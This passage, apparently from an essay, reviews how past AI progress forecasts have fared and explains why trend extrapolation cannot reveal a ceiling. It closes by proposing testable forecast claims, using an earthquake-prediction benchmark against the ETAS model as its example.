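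The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was more careful but still too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that this put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario.

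A correct forecast of test scores can also mislead people about practical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares trends in METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google released about their internal research tasks. The trends imply that AI can handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI found and 41 times as long as Google found. Todd was also right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far.

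### Technical and political forecasts

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who forecast AI well did so mainly on technical questions. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. He correctly predicted that chatbots would turn into agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run of 2024. But he also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological networks, which mostly didn't happen. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete.

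Nardo explains that a forecaster could extend a graph of computing power or test scores, but no such graph exists for how a president will think about AI. Companies also order chips and build data centers years before they use them, so forecasters can already see much of next year's computing power. A political outcome, by contrast, may depend on one election or a few people's decisions.

Kokotajlo's record is only one person's, and technical forecasts can also fail. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Political choices, such as government restrictions on chips or training, can also break technical trends.

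### Why a trend doesn't show where it will end

AI researchers get data much more often than seismologists. They can test a new model in days, while Parkfield produced one magnitude 6 earthquake in 38 years. But earthquakes have followed the same statistical laws for as long as anyone has kept good records, and faults don't react to forecasts. AI progress depends on money, chips and researchers, which people reallocate in response to forecasts. Developers also train models to do well on popular tests. And this is the first long boom in deep learning, so there is no base rate for how such booms end.

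A steady trend also says very little about a ceiling ahead of it. A simple model of growth toward a ceiling is

dy/dt = k y (1 − y/L),

where y is the level of some ability, L is its ceiling and k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, growth is only 5% slower than it would be with no ceiling at all. An ability that would otherwise double every year grows 1.93-fold, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. About four years later it reaches half the ceiling, and its growth rate has fallen by half. Today's smooth curves are therefore compatible with a ceiling a few years away and with none.

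*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) compares AI forecasts with computer models from the 1970s that projected population growth leading to global collapse. The comparison is a fair warning that exponential growth can end, but it gives no reason to expect AI's growth to end at any particular time. Extending a trend can also give the wrong date for a milestone when nobody knows how far the trend must go to reach it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that Ajeya Cotra's forecast from the early 2020s correctly predicted the gains from larger models, but that its central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible.

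Understanding the mechanisms would help predict AI progress too. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect progress to slow because computing power for training and the number of researchers will grow more slowly. AI that speeds up its own development has the opposite effect. People can measure both effects, which makes them more useful than a general claim that AI will soon stop improving or will keep improving exponentially. But nobody has a theory that uses them to predict when AI will stop improving. Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that even with hindsight, he knows of no principle that should have led people to predict what deep learning achieved.

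### A claim that someone could test

Seismologists require a prediction to state a place, a time and a size, and they compare it with a baseline. A claim that AI will reach a limit, or that it won't, should likewise name the task, the data the AI may use, a date and a baseline. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports Amodei's forecast that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things." That forecast had a date but no agreed test.

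Claims about AI forecasters have similar gaps. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that AI will become only slightly better than people at forecasting, because most things people want to predict are chaotic. This claim needs a number for "slightly". It also needs to specify the task, since the argument relies partly on sports, where the limits may be much tighter than in geopolitics. Narayanan and Kapoor name the task and the people AI must beat, but not the margin or the date.

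A complete claim about earthquakes might read:

> From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029, no AI model that uses only earthquake catalogs will average an information gain over ETAS of more than 0.5 natural-log units per earthquake in one-day-ahead forecasts of California earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more.

Each model would have to submit its forecasts before the day began. ETAS would use the same catalog and simulate full cascades of aftershocks, which the version QuakeGen beat did not. A model with a gain of 0.5 gives the earthquakes that happen about 65% more probability than ETAS does. QuakeGen's gain one day ahead was 0.17, so passing 0.5 would be a large advance.

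Southern California alone has several hundred earthquakes of this size in a typical year. If the gain varies by about 2 units from one earthquake to the next, 600 independent earthquakes would determine the average gain to within about 0.16 units. Earthquakes cluster, so the real uncertainty would be larger. With many entries, the best one could also pass partly by luck, so a winner should have to repeat the result in 2030.

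Anyone who thinks earthquake catalogs still hold a lot of unused information has reason to bet against this claim. If a model passes and repeats its result, the claim is false. If much more capable AI systems try and all fail, that would be evidence of a limit on forecasts made from catalogs, but not on forecasts made with sensors inside the faults.
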